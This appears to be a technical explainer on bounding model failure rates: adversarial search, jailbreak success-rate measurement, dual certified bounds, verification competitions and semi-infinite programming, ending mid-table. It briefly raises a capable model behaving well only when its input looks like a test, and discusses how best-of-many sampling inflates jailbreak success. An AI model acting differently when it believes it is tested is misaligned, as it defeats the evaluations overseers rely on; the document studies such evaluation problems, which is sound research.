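# Whether searching for worst-case inputs can bound a model's failure rate

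## Failure rates, worst cases and what a search returns

Adversarial testing means looking for inputs on which a machine-learning model fails. With an image classifier, a tester takes a picture that the model labels correctly and searches for a change to the pixels, often too slight for a person to notice, that makes the model mislabel it. With a language model, the tester searches for a jailbreak, which is a prompt that gets the model to comply with a request its developer trained it to refuse. The result is usually a percentage, such as accuracy under attack or the share of requests for which a jailbreak worked. People use this percentage to argue that one model is safer than another, or that a fix has helped. But the search can miss inputs that cause failures, which makes the model look better than it is.

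Robustness researchers learned from experience that a search can miss the worst input. Someone would propose a defence and show that it withstood the known attacks, and then a stronger attack would break it. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) pointed out that nobody can be certain a given attack finds the most damaging input.

Safety researchers worry more about very rare, very bad behaviour. The running example in the Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* is an AI engineering assistant that must never propose something like a doomsday device. A red team (testers who play the attacker) might never find an input that triggers such a proposal, but the assistant could still make one in use. Ordinary users enter inputs that nobody tried, hostile users may search harder than the red team did, and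 a capable enough model might behave well only when its input looks like a test. *Learning Theory*, a research agenda from the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), similarly argues that evidence about average behaviour does not give high assurance if an attacker can force the model into a rare unsafe state. Its open problems include bounding the probability that a jailbreak remains and bounding the largest harm that an adversary of given power could cause.

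### Three quantities

The function f(x) is the model's loss on an input x. In the simplest case, the loss is 1 if the model fails and 0 otherwise. For a language model that samples its answers at random, f(x) can be the probability that its answer fails.

The *worst-case loss* is the largest value of f(x) over all inputs in a stated set. (Strictly, it is the supremum, the smallest number that f(x) never exceeds, because an infinite set may have no worst input.) Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018) note in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* that the naive way to compute it is to try every input, which can take an amount of computation that grows exponentially with the number of input dimensions.

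The *average failure rate* is the probability that a model fails on an input drawn from a stated distribution. The Alignment Research Center wants to estimate this rate even when it is so low that billions of samples might contain no failure.

*Adversarial error* is the share of test items for which at least one allowed change makes the model fail. The tester fixes the set of allowed changes for each item, for instance raising or lowering each pixel value by a small amount. *Probabilistically Robust Learning* (Robey, Chamon and colleagues, 2022) defines the loss on one item as 1 if some allowed change causes misclassification and 0 otherwise.

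For a fixed model, the failure rate under random changes cannot exceed the adversarial error on the same items, because if some fraction of the allowed changes to an item cause failure, at least one does. Adversarial error cannot exceed the worst-case loss over a set that contains all the changed items. *Robustness between the worst and average case*, by Rice, Bair and colleagues, connects average and worst-case loss by raising the loss to a power q, averaging it over random changes and taking the q-th root. At q = 1 the result is the plain average. As q grows, high losses get more weight, and in the limit the result is the maximum loss. These inequalities hold only for matching sets and distributions. A failure rate measured on one population of inputs can easily exceed the adversarial error measured on another.

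The differences can be enormous, even for a tiny network. Take one with a single input between −1 and 1 and three hidden ReLU units (a ReLU passes positive numbers through and turns negative ones into 0):

f(x) = 1000·ReLU(x − 0.699) − 2000·ReLU(x − 0.7) + 1000·ReLU(x − 0.701)

The output is 0 except for inputs between 0.699 and 0.701, where it rises to 1 at 0.7 and falls back to 0. Any output above 0 counts as a failure.

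| Quantity | Taken over | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Average failure rate | inputs drawn uniformly from −1 to 1 | 0.001 |
| Adversarial error | test items spread evenly from −1 to 1, each movable by up to 0.1 within that range | 0.101 |
| Worst-case loss | every input from −1 to 1 | 1 |

The spike is 0.002 wide in a range of length 2, so the average failure rate is 0.001. Any test item between 0.599 and 0.801 can be moved into the spike, and that interval is 0.202 wide, so the adversarial error is 0.101. Failure is certain at the worst input, so the worst case is 1. If the spike were a thousand times narrower, the average failure rate would fall to one in a million, but the adversarial error would barely change and the worst case would still be 1.

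Robey and colleagues cite theoretical and empirical work attributing adversarial examples to regions of small volume, so the spike exaggerates a problem that researchers take seriously. They propose ignoring such regions up to a chosen tolerance. With a tolerance of 1% of the inputs, the spike network gets a perfect score of 0, which is reasonable if inputs arrive at random but not if someone is searching for the spike.

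Worst-case loss also leaves out how often a network fails. A network that output 1 everywhere would have the same worst-case loss as the spike network. *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification* (2019) gives the example of a medical scan classifier that might withstand every allowed change on 80% of patients' images but often fail under ordinary camera noise on the other 20%. A hospital would do better to buy a classifier that withstands 95% of random noise overall, even if it withstands the worst change on far fewer images.

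### Searching by gradient

Mądry and colleagues define training a robust classifier as choosing weights that keep the loss small under the worst allowed change to each picture. Finding that change is the inner problem, and attacking a network means trying to solve it.

Their method, projected gradient search, starts at the picture or at a random point near it. It computes the gradient, the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and takes a small step that way. If the step leaves the allowed set, the method moves back to the nearest allowed point (the projection). It repeats this for a fixed number of steps and can then restart from a new random point. For MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, Mądry and colleagues took 40 steps of 0.01 per pixel and let each pixel change by at most 0.3 in total. Tokens (words or pieces of words) can't be changed by small amounts, so the analogous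 search on a language model swaps a few tokens at a time and keeps the swaps that make the failing answer more likely.

A search that follows the gradient stops wherever the gradient is zero, whether or not that point is a maximum. *On Neural Network approximation of ideal adversarial attack* (2023) describes this for an idealised search that moves continuously, which also stops at the edge of the allowed set when the gradient points straight outwards. The spike network has zero gradient on 99.9% of its range, so a search that starts at 0.2 stays there however many steps it runs.

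The usual remedy is to restart the search from random points, which helps most attacks because it explores more of the input space, according to *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (2019). On the spike network, a uniformly random start lands in the spike with probability 0.001. Any start that lands there is already a failure, so the gradient contributes nothing and the search is just random sampling. The chance that 1,000 starts all miss is 0.999 to the power 1,000, or about 0.37, and it takes roughly 3,000 starts to bring that chance below 5%. A tester needs to know the spike's width to calculate these numbers. Without it, a tester who finds no failures in 1,000 starts can't tell from that result whether the network has a spike.

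Results on real networks have been more encouraging. Mądry and colleagues ran the search from 100,000 random points around individual test images and found many separate maxima with nearly the same value and no outliers. This is decent evidence about where gradient searches end up. Because the starting points were random, it also puts a statistical limit on how much of the allowed set could lead a gradient search to a higher maximum. It does not limit how high that maximum could be, and Mądry and colleagues acknowledge that isolated maxima with much larger values could exist.

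Their results also illustrate how much the search budget matters. On one MNIST network, error on unmodified digits was 1.2%. A single gradient step raised it to 4.4%, 40 steps to 6.8% and 100 steps to 8.2%. With 20 restarts, 40 steps gave 9.6% and 100 steps gave 10.7%. Each figure is a lower bound on the network's adversarial error, so the highest, 10.7%, makes the others redundant.

### Attack success rate

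An *attack success rate* is the share of test items on which a particular search, with a given budget and judge of success, found a failure. If the judge makes no mistakes, this rate is a lower bound on the adversarial error for the same items and allowed changes. Judging is trivial for image classifiers, since the label is either right or wrong. Judging a language model's output is harder, and if the judge makes mistakes, the attack success rate may not bound the adversarial error.

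Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, treat the rate as a measurement and ask what it measures. Suppose the true share of successful attacks is α. A judge, often another language model, recognises a fraction TPR of the real failures and wrongly flags a fraction FPR of the harmless answers. The expected attack success rate is then

TPR·α + FPR·(1 − α)

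In the worked example, two models both have α = 0.5 and the judge is 80% accurate on each, but the measured rates are 0.60 and 0.46 because the judge makes a different mix of false positives and false negatives on each model. At α = 0, the measured rate equals the judge's false positive rate (FPR), so a success rate above zero doesn't prove that the model ever failed, and someone has to read the answers to find out.

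The choice of requests also matters. Chouldechova and colleagues looked at a published set of 160 supposedly harmful prompts and checked the ten filed under political activities against the policy of the developer, OpenAI. Complying with one would clearly have violated the policy, while seven were borderline and two were fine.

An attack's measured success rate also depends on the number of tries. One published comparison on Llama 2, a family of open language models from Meta, reported a success rate of 0.89 for a new attack and 0.31 for an older one. The new attack could pick the best of 392 answers per request, while the older one got a single answer. If an input has a 1% chance of producing a failing answer, 392 draws will include at least one failure with probability 0.98, so this difference alone might account for much of the gap. Chouldechova and colleagues then tried a crude baseline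 on a smaller Llama 2 model. They sent each unmodified request 50 times, with the sampling set to be highly random, and counted a success if any answer complied. This baseline scored 0.83. The best of 17 jailbreak methods in an earlier evaluation had scored 0.88 on that model, under a similar though not identical judge.

What an attack success rate measures therefore depends on how researchers compute it. If they score one answer per unmodified request, it estimates the average failure rate over requests. With hundreds of tries, it comes closer to measuring whether any failing answer exists, and it gives little information about how likely such an answer is on a given try.

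### What a found failure proves, and what an upper bound needs

Chouldechova and colleagues exempt red teaming from their criticism when it serves as an "existence proof", and a search is a valid way to provide one. Once a tester has an input x and has checked that the model fails on it, the worst case is at least f(x), even if x came from a weak method, a lucky guess or a leaked prompt.

An upper bound is a claim about every input. Robey and colleagues write the worst case as the smallest number t for which f(x) ≤ t at all allowed x. Each input adds its own condition, and a search checks only the conditions for the inputs it tries. On the spike network, a search can try a thousand inputs and find f(x) ≤ 0 at every one, even though f(x) is above 0 at some input it didn't try.

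Uesato and colleagues point out that error on a held-out test set is an unbiased estimate of the average error, too high on some samples and too low on others, but the loss found by a search can only underestimate the worst-case loss. They call the shortfall a model's *obscurity* to that search, and they showed that it can be large. PixelDefend, a defence for CIFAR-10 (a set of small colour photographs), had an accuracy of 75% under its original evaluation, which their stronger search reduced to below 10%. Another defence, on the larger ImageNet collection, fell from 75% to 0%. For a CIFAR-10 network trained by Mądry and colleagues' method, the original figure was 47%, and Uesato and colleagues could report only that the true figure is lower. Anyone comparing the original figures would probably have ranked the two CIFAR-10 defences in the wrong order.

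To bound the worst case from above takes a different kind of computation, and the result is a *certificate*: a proof that no input in the stated set makes the model fail, or that its failure rate is below a stated number. Search and certificate together enclose the truth:

value found by search ≤ true worst case ≤ certified value

Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Certified Defenses against Adversarial Examples*, derive a chain of this form for networks with one hidden layer. At the bottom is the margin by which any given attack makes a wrong label beat the right one. Above it is the margin under the best possible attack, which nobody can compute efficiently. At the top is the maximum of an easier problem, a *relaxation*, whose allowed solutions include all those of the original, so its maximum is at least as large. (A dual bound, which puts a price on breaking each constraint,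 is one way to compute such a ceiling.)

An intermediate bound in their chain is simple enough to try on the spike network. Starting from x, the output cannot rise by more than the distance travelled times the steepest slope anywhere in the set. From x = 0, the distance is at most 1 and the steepest slope is 1,000, so the output can rise by at most 1,000. If the search misses the spike, the true maximum of 1 is bounded below by 0 and above by 1,000, which is valid but not much help.

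Raghunathan and colleagues got tighter bounds on MNIST, with changes of up to 0.1 per pixel. Their network misclassified 4.2% of clean digits. Gradient search raised the error to about 16%, and the certificate capped it at 35% for any attack, so the true adversarial error is between the two. They also compared their network with two others of the same architecture, one trained against gradient search and one trained by Kolter and Wong against a bound from linear programming.

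| What the network was trained against | Error found by gradient search | Lowest certified ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient search | 11% | too loose to be useful |
| Raghunathan and colleagues' bound | 15–16% | 35% |
| Linear-programming bound | 22% | 26% |

The network in the top row ranks best by what the search found, but the one in the bottom row ranks best by what anyone can guarantee. The top network may well be the most robust of the three, but nobody had shown it. Raghunathan and colleagues also give a reason to distrust the search ranking. Training against a search lowers a lower bound, and it can do so by producing a network on which the search does badly. Training against an upper bound has the opposite effect, because a network on which the bound is loose scores worse.

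## How Lagrangian duality bounds the worst case of a fixed model

The certified upper bounds in the MNIST comparison all came from relaxations, and Lagrangian duality is a general way to build one. *A Dual Approach to Scalable Verification of Deep Networks* (Dvijotham, Stanforth and colleagues, 2018) applies it to feedforward networks of any depth with almost any activation function (the non-linear function, such as a ReLU, that each neuron applies to its weighted sum). The verifier has the trained network's fixed weights and uses them to compute a number that the loss cannot exceed on any allowed input.

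### Verification as a maximisation

Verification starts from a specification, which is a condition that the output must meet for every allowed input. For a picture of a 3, one condition is that the network's score for "8" never exceeds its score for "3", however an attacker changes the pixels within the limit. The violation is the score for "8" minus the score for "3", and the condition holds if the largest possible violation is 0 or less. There are nine wrong digits, so certifying one picture takes nine maximisations. The same form covers other conditions, such as requiring that an output never fall when an input rises. It also covers other sets of inputs, such as all pictures that differ from the original in at most k pixels.

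Dvijotham and colleagues treat every intermediate value in the network as a variable of its own. Let a₀ be the input, zₖ the weighted sums in layer k, and aₖ₊₁ the activations that the layer passes on. The problem is to

maximise c·aₙ + d

subject to zₖ = Wₖaₖ + bₖ and aₖ₊₁ = h(zₖ) in every layer k = 0, …, n − 1, with a₀ in the allowed set.

W and b are the network's weights and biases, h is the activation function, and c and d define the violation. In the example, c has a 1 for the label "8", a −1 for "3" and zeros elsewhere. The input determines all the other variables, so the problem is still the same, but the layers are now written as explicit equations that a verifier can loosen.

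The problem is difficult because it is not convex. In a convex problem, the average of two allowed solutions is also allowed, and a search that can't improve its answer locally has found the best one. A single ReLU violates the averaging condition. Its input and output can be (−1, 0) or (1, 1), but not the midpoint (0, ½), because ReLU(0) is 0. Dvijotham and colleagues show that finding the true maximum is NP-hard in general, so they compute an upper bound instead.

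### Putting a price on each equation

The relaxation drops the equations and adds a penalty for breaking each one. Every weighted sum gets a multiplier μ and every activation gets a multiplier λ, and the quantity to maximise becomes

c·h(zₙ₋₁) + d + Σ μₖ·(Wₖaₖ + bₖ − zₖ) + Σ λₖ·(h(zₖ) − aₖ₊₁)

The first sum runs over all layers and the second over all but the last, whose activations already appear in the objective. (Dvijotham and colleagues write the differences in the opposite order, which only flips the signs of the multipliers.) Multipliers can be positive or negative, so violating an equation raises the Lagrangian in one direction and lowers it in the other.

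The input must still stay in the allowed set, and every z and a must still stay in a range that it provably never leaves. To find these ranges, interval arithmetic computes the smallest and largest weighted sum that the previous layer's ranges permit, applies the activation function to both, and moves on to the next layer. The ranges are often loose, but a verifier can tighten any neuron's range by treating that neuron as the output and running the whole dual method on it.

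Without the equations linking the variables, the maximisation splits into small independent problems. An activation a appears only multiplied by a constant, so its best value is the top of its range if the constant is positive and the bottom if it is negative. A weighted sum z appears only in the expression λh(z) − μz. For a ReLU, this expression is two straight lines that meet at 0, so the maximum is at 0 or at an end of the range. For a sigmoid or tanh, the maximum is at an end of the range or at a point where the slope is zero, which a formula gives. The input appears in a linear expression. If each pixel can move by up to ε, the maximum of this expression is its value at the original picture plus ε times the sum of the absolute values of its coefficients.

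The sum of these maxima and the constants is the dual value for the chosen multipliers. The last step is to adjust the multipliers to minimize that value. This problem is convex even though the original was not, because the dual value is a maximum of functions that are linear in the multipliers. A subgradient method (gradient descent adapted to functions with kinks) can therefore approach the lowest value without getting stuck in a local minimum above it.

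### Why any multipliers give a valid bound

Running the network on any allowed input produces values that satisfy every equation, so every difference in the penalty terms is zero, and the relaxed objective equals the true violation whatever the multipliers are. The relaxed problem maximises over a set that contains these values and many others, so its maximum is at least as large as the true violation for every allowed input, including the worst one.

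This argument is weak duality. It doesn't assume convexity or any property of the multipliers, so they can come from an optimisation, a guess or a previous network. Dvijotham and colleagues call their method "anytime" because a verifier can stop adjusting the multipliers at any point and still have a valid bound. If the bound drops to 0 or below, the specification holds and further adjustment is unnecessary.

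Stopping a dual optimisation too early overstates the network's worst case, while stopping an attack too early understates it.

Even with weak duality, the total may not be an upper bound if a verifier underestimates the maximum of one of the small problems or uses a range that excludes some values a neuron can take. Dvijotham and colleagues avoid this by splitting the relaxed problem until each piece has an exact solution.

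A dual value above 0 is inconclusive, because the specification may be false or the bound may be loose. The method is sound (it never certifies a false claim) but not complete (it leaves some true claims unproved).

### Two neurons that cancel

The smallest interesting case has one input x between −1 and 1 and two ReLU neurons that both receive x. The output is the first neuron minus the second:

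f(x) = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x)

The output is always 0, so the true maximum is 0. A verifier that computes the two neurons separately doesn't know this. It gives each neuron its own copy of the input, z₁ and z₂, with the equations z₁ = x and z₂ = x, and attaches multipliers μ₁ and μ₂. The relaxed problem is to maximise

ReLU(z₁) − ReLU(z₂) + μ₁(x − z₁) + μ₂(x − z₂)

with x, z₁ and z₂ each free to take any value from −1 to 1. It separates into three pieces:

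- The input's piece is (μ₁ + μ₂)x, with maximum |μ₁ + μ₂|.
- The first neuron's piece is ReLU(z₁) − μ₁z₁. Its values at −1, 0 and 1 are μ₁, 0 and 1 − μ₁, and its maximum is the largest of these.
- The second neuron's piece is −ReLU(z₂) − μ₂z₂. Its values at the same points are μ₂, 0 and −1 − μ₂, and again the largest counts.

| μ₁ | μ₂ | Input | First neuron | Second neuron | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
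| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | −7 | 4 | 3 | 6 | 13 |
| 1 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| ½ | −½ | 0 | ½ | 0 | ½ |

All four bounds are valid, since none is below 0. With zero multipliers, the verifier can set z₁ to 1 and z₂ to 0 without penalty, which gives the same bound as interval arithmetic. The multipliers 3 and −7 are a deliberately bad guess, but they still give a valid bound.

No choice of multipliers gives a bound below ½. The first neuron's piece is at least the larger of μ₁ and 1 − μ₁, which is never below ½, and the other two pieces are never negative. The duality gap, the difference between the best dual bound and the true optimum, is therefore ½, and optimizing the multipliers for longer would not reduce it.

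At the best multipliers, z₁ = −1 and z₁ = 1 are equally good for the first neuron, while z₂ = 0 is best for the second. Averaging the first neuron's two best values gives an input of 0 and an output of ½, the midpoint that a real ReLU cannot produce.

### The linear program underneath, and two other duals

That midpoint is no accident. For ReLU networks, Dvijotham and colleagues prove that their dual is equivalent to the dual of a linear program that Ehlers had published in 2017. The linear program replaces each ReLU with a triangle. If a neuron's weighted sum z lies between a negative number l and a positive number u, its output a can be anything that satisfies

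a ≥ 0, a ≥ z and a ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l)

The first two conditions put a on or above the ReLU's graph, and the third keeps it on or below the straight line joining the graph's two ends. A neuron whose input range doesn't cross zero needs no triangle, because it is always off or always on and therefore linear. A linear program with a finite optimum has no duality gap, so the best multipliers give exactly the triangle program's maximum. In the cancelling example, the triangle lets the first neuron output ½ at x = 0 while the second outputs 0.

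The spike network shows how loose the triangle program's bound can be. When x is between −1 and 1, each of the network's three neurons can be on or off, and the program's maximum is 510. This is about half the steepest-slope bound of 1,000, but 510 times the true maximum of 1.

*Provable Defenses against Adversarial Examples via the Convex Outer Adversarial Polytope* (Wong and Kolter, 2017) starts with the same triangles but avoids running an optimiser for each picture. Its dual has one free number α between 0 and 1 for each neuron that might be on or off, and any choice of α gives a valid bound. Wong and Kolter set α to u/(u − l), and computing the bound then takes one backward pass through a network very similar to the one that computes gradients. In the cancelling example, the bound for a given α is ½ + |½ − α|, and their rule sets α to ½, which gives the lowest possible value. The pass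 is fast enough to repeat throughout training, and they trained a convolutional network for MNIST whose certified error was 5.8% for changes of up to 0.1 per pixel. Raghunathan and colleagues certified 35% for a smaller, fully connected network, so the difference is not all due to the bound. On networks of that smaller kind, Wong and Kolter's method gave lower certified error but higher ordinary error.

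Raghunathan and colleagues start from the steepest slope instead of triangles, and they let each hidden neuron's slope be any number from 0 to 1, regardless of the input. This leaves a quadratic problem that resembles MAXCUT, an NP-hard problem about dividing a graph in two. They relax it to a semidefinite program, which optimises over a matrix instead of a vector. Its dual involves a largest eigenvalue, and again any values of the dual variables give a valid bound. The semidefinite program doesn't depend on the picture, so a verifier solves it once for each pair of labels and reuses the answer on the whole test set. But letting the slopes vary independently can make the bound loose. On the cancelling pair, starting from x = 0, the bound is no better than 1, because it allows the first neuron to be on while the second is off, even though they switch together in the real network.

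Both of these bounds work best on networks trained to make them tight. Dvijotham and colleagues wanted a bound for networks somebody else had trained. They obtained what they believed were the first non-trivial certified bounds on CIFAR-10, though they describe the classifier as rather poor.

### Branch and bound

A triangle is loose because its neuron could be on or off. Splitting the problem into cases can fix the neuron's state in each case. In the cancelling example, we can split the input range at 0. When x is between −1 and 0, both neurons output 0, and zero multipliers give a bound of 0. When x is between 0 and 1, both neurons output x, and the multipliers 1 and −1 give a bound of 0. Every input is in one of the two halves, so the bound for the whole range is the larger of the two bounds, which is 0 and leaves no gap.

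The spike network also needs only one cut. Cutting at 0.7, where its middle neuron switches on, and recomputing the ranges lowers the triangle bound from 510 to 1 on each side. The output at 0.7 is 1, so the bound is exact. Random starts can easily miss this spike, but a verifier can calculate the switching point from the weights.

Branch and bound repeats this procedure automatically. The verifier computes a bound for the whole problem and stops if it is 0 or less. Otherwise it splits the problem in two, bounds each part, discards any part whose bound is 0 or less, and splits the rest again. Most verifiers also run an attack, which can end the search by finding an input on which the model fails. If time runs out, the largest bound among the remaining parts is still a valid bound for the whole problem.

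A verifier can cut on a neuron instead of the input, treating "on" and "off" as separate cases, but the result depends on which neuron it chooses. In the cancelling example, cutting on the first neuron brings the bound to 0 in both cases. The first neuron's triangle is the loose one, so cutting on the second leaves the bound at ½ unless the verifier also uses that cut to narrow the first neuron's range. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes an addition to the winning verifier, α,β-CROWN, that uses cuts to narrow ranges in this way. Its developers report that the addition reduced the problem size and total running time by over 50% on a set of control problems.

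For ReLU networks, this process must eventually finish. Once every doubtful neuron is fixed as on or off, the network is linear on that part of the problem, no triangles remain and the bound is exact. PyRAT, another competitor in 2025, is described by its developers as complete for ReLU networks "given enough time". Smooth activation functions never become exactly linear, however finely a verifier cuts the problem, so proving a specification that holds only narrowly can take very many cuts.

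Solving the problem exactly can take an enormous amount of time. The first version of *Provable Defenses* (Kolter and Wong, 2017) writes the exact problem as an integer program with one yes-or-no variable per ReLU, recording whether it is on. (Letting those variables take any value between 0 and 1 gives back the triangles.) With m doubtful neurons, there are up to 2ᵐ combinations. ACAS Xu, a standard test case, consists of small networks that advise aircraft how to avoid collisions. Each network has 300 neurons, which would give about 2 × 10⁹⁰ combinations if all were in doubt. Branch and bound is practical only when it can discard large groups of combinations early, and a tighter dual bound lets it discard them earlier.

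### What current verifiers can handle

The competition has run every year since 2020. Entrants submit verifiers, and the organisers run them on rented machines of equal cost, with a time limit for each question. A verifier earns 10 points for a correct proof or a valid counterexample and loses 150 for a wrong answer. α,β-CROWN won in 2025 and 2026. It passes linear bounds through the network much as Wong and Kolter's method does, but it optimises them by gradient ascent and adds branch and bound. It does this on a graphics processor.

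*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports on 13 verifiers and a main track of 3,373 questions. α,β-CROWN settled 3,164 of them, or 94%, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. The runner-up, Vibecheck, settled 3,108. Its developers built it in two months with Claude Code, an AI coding tool.

Kaulen also entered a deliberately basic verifier, SuperSimple, which runs a gradient attack and then computes dual-style bounds without any cutting.

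| Verifier | Counterexamples | Proofs |
|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 1,182 | 1,982 |
| SuperSimple | 1,007 | 544 |

SuperSimple's simple attack found 85% as many counterexamples as the winner, but its simple bounds produced only 27% as many proofs. Branch and bound doesn't explain the whole difference, because SuperSimple ran without a graphics processor and took part in fewer benchmarks.

The 94% is not an estimate of how often verification works on an arbitrary network, because the entrants vote on which benchmarks enter the main track and the people who propose benchmarks often filter the questions. Kaulen tested more systematically, running α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test pictures for each of six image classifiers, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per picture. Of the 60,000 runs, 2,994 timed out. The six networks were all trained with methods designed to make them easy to certify. The two networks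 below classify CIFAR-10 pictures and differ in width, and each pixel can change by up to 2/255.

| Network | Ordinary accuracy | Proved robust | Timed out | Range for the true robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrower | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% | 66.0–72.6% |
| Wider | 85.4% | 60.3% | 14.3% | 60.3–74.6% |

The narrower network has the better certificate, but the ranges overlap, so the wider one could be more robust. Nearly 17 minutes of computation per image was not enough to determine which network is more robust.

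A network's parameter count is a poor guide to whether it can be verified. The largest network in the 2026 competition was VGG16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters, but it had only 18 questions, some of which let only one pixel vary. Another benchmark has networks with up to 67 million parameters but just two inputs. Most of the image questions concern small changes to one picture, so their answers bound adversarial error. Benchmarks that cover every input a system could receive, which is closer to worst-case loss over all inputs, use much smaller networks. One of these, cersyve, checks safety conditions for control systems over their entire bounded state space, using networks with two to six inputs and between 1,000 and 4,000 parameters.

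The software can also be wrong when the mathematics is right. Eight of the 13 verifiers in 2026 gave at least one answer that the organisers marked as incorrect or missing its counterexample. α,β-CROWN had one, NeuralSAT (which came fourth) had 94, and a newcomer, Agate, had 955, which its author attributes partly to a late bug in how it reported counterexamples. The organisers usually don't know the right answer in advance, so they mostly catch a false proof only if another verifier produces a valid counterexample. To catch more of them, one benchmark encodes logic puzzles with known answers as networks, and another plants counterexamples that are hard to find with gradient attacks. Ladner and colleagues eventually want to require verifiers to output proofs that others can check.

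Many proofs also assume that the network computes with exact real numbers, but computers round at every step. The competition's earlier rules accepted counterexamples that missed the stated limits by a small tolerance, so one verifier could prove a property, another could refute it, and both could count as correct. The 2026 rules require the input to meet its limits exactly, but the result for a case very close to the boundary can still depend on the software that runs the network.

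One entrant, SobolBox, searches by sampling inputs and optimising from the most promising ones, then declares the property proved if the outputs it has seen stay far enough inside the limits. Its developer calls these answers "high-confidence but unsound". SobolBox gave 204 of them, and the organisers marked only two of all its answers as incorrect. Searches evidently can be right most of the time on small networks, but we can't tell from these results which of the remaining answers are wrong, because nobody had to prove them.

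Transformers, the architecture behind language models, are harder for these methods. Their attention layers multiply activations by one another, so the relaxed problem no longer separates neatly into one-variable problems. α,β-CROWN's developers contributed a benchmark of two small vision transformers, one with two layers and one with three, each with about 70,000 parameters. They had to simplify the usual design to make verification feasible. The networks classify CIFAR-10 images with about 60% accuracy, and the verification problems allow each pixel to change by up to 1/255.

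The main track covers language through safeNLP, which supplies 1,080 of the 3,373 questions, but none of the track's networks generates text. The safeNLP classifiers recognise, for example, when a user is asking whether they are talking to a machine. A separate language model first turns each sentence into a list of numbers. The verifier checks not this model but only the classifier, which reads 30 of the numbers and has a single hidden layer of 128 neurons. For each sentence, the benchmark's designers generated rewordings and drew the smallest box containing all the resulting points. The verifier must show that the classifier gives the right answer throughout the box. A proof covers every point in the box, including points that no sentence produces, but a new rewording can land outside it.

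## Semi-infinite programming and models chosen against infinitely many inputs

A verifier takes a trained network as given, but a developer can also change it, usually by running an attack, training on the inputs found, and repeating until the attack finds little. The developer then has a low loss on finitely many inputs and wants to conclude something about all the others. Mathematicians have studied this step since the 1960s as semi-infinite programming.

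### One constraint for every input

A *semi-infinite program* is an optimisation problem with finitely many variables and infinitely many constraints. Harwood, Papageorgiou and Trespalacios (2019), in *A note on semi-infinite program bounding methods*, give the general form, which with a change of letters is to

minimise f(w) subject to g(w, x) ≤ 0 for every x in a set X

The decision variable is w, for instance a network's weights, and each input x adds one constraint, g(w, x) ≤ 0. To check a particular w, one solves the inner problem of finding the largest value of g(w, x) over all x. If that value is 0 or less, w satisfies every constraint.

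Robust training fits this form if we again write the worst-case loss as the smallest number t that no input's loss exceeds. The developer then chooses both w and t to

minimise t subject to loss(w, x) ≤ t for every allowed input x

Each picture in a training set has its own t and infinitely many constraints, one for each allowed change to that picture. The developer minimises the average of the t's.

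The rewriting shows what goes wrong when a developer enforces only some of the constraints, though it doesn't make the problem easier. With fewer conditions on t, its minimum can be too low but not too high.

### Adding the worst input, one round at a time

The standard approach is an *exchange method*, which Wang and Guo (2013), in *Semidefinite relaxations for semi-infinite polynomial programming*, describe as follows:

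1. Choose a finite set of inputs and find the best decision for those inputs alone.
2. Search all of X for the input whose constraint this decision violates most.
3. If it violates none, stop. Otherwise add that input to the set and start again.

Suppose we want to choose a number c that minimises the largest distance from c to any x between 0 and 1. The answer is c = 0.5, where that distance is 0.5. An exchange method that starts with the inputs 0.2 and 0.6 reaches this answer in three rounds.

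| Round | Inputs enforced | Chosen c | Reported t | True worst case for this c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2, 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.6, at x = 1 |
| 2 | 0.2, 0.6, 1 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.6, at x = 0 |
| 3 | 0, 0.2, 0.6, 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5, at x = 0 and x = 1 |

The reported value never falls from one round to the next, because each round adds constraints and removes none. Wang and Guo prove that it also never exceeds the true optimum, which is 0.5 here. The true worst case for the current c can't be below 0.5, since no choice of c does better. So every round gives

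reported t ≤ best achievable worst case ≤ true worst case of the current choice

The number on the right is how badly the current model can fail, and finding it requires solving the inner problem exactly. The reported t is a lower bound on that number.

Now suppose the search in round 1 tries only inputs between 0.2 and 0.6. These inputs are all within 0.2 of c = 0.4, so the search finds no violation and the method stops. It reports 0.2 when the true worst case is 0.6, and never discovers that c = 0.5 would have been better. Almost any other search would have avoided the mistake here, because 60% of the inputs violate the reported value. The same mistake is easy to make on the spike network, where 0.1% of the inputs cause failure.

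Adversarial training resembles an exchange method, with the attack as the inner search and the weight update as the new decision. But it takes a small step in the weights instead of finding the best weights for the inputs collected so far, and it usually discards those inputs and searches for new ones against the updated network. The reported loss can therefore fall as well as rise, and it no longer bounds the lowest worst-case loss any network could achieve, though it is still a lower bound on the current network's worst-case loss.

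*Adversarial Robustness with Semi-Infinite Constrained Learning* (Robey, Chamon and colleagues, 2021) reports that training with a weak inner search can leave a model vulnerable to stronger attacks. An MNIST network trained against an attack that takes a single gradient step had 98.1% accuracy under that attack but 13.0% under an attack with ten steps. A network trained against a multi-step search had 93.1% accuracy under the ten-step attack. The first network rarely failed on the inputs its own search could find, just as c = 0.4 had no failures between 0.2 and 0.6.

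### Searches that find failures but not the worst ones

A search can also mislead when it finds a violated constraint in every round. In 2011, Alexander Mitsos published a method for semi-infinite programs that relied on the claim that adding any violated constraint, not necessarily the most violated one, is enough for the reported value to converge to the right answer. Harwood and colleagues showed that this claim is false.

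In their counterexample, the goal is to find the largest w between −1 and 1 such that 2w ≤ x for every x between −1 and 1. The tightest constraint is at x = −1, so the correct answer is w = −½. The method starts with no constraints, at w = 1. Suppose the search returns x = 1, a violation because 2 > 1. Adding the constraint at x = 1 lowers w to ½. The search then returns x = ½, another violation, and w drops to ¼.

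| Round | w | Violation the search finds | Worst violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 2 | ½ | ½ | 2 |
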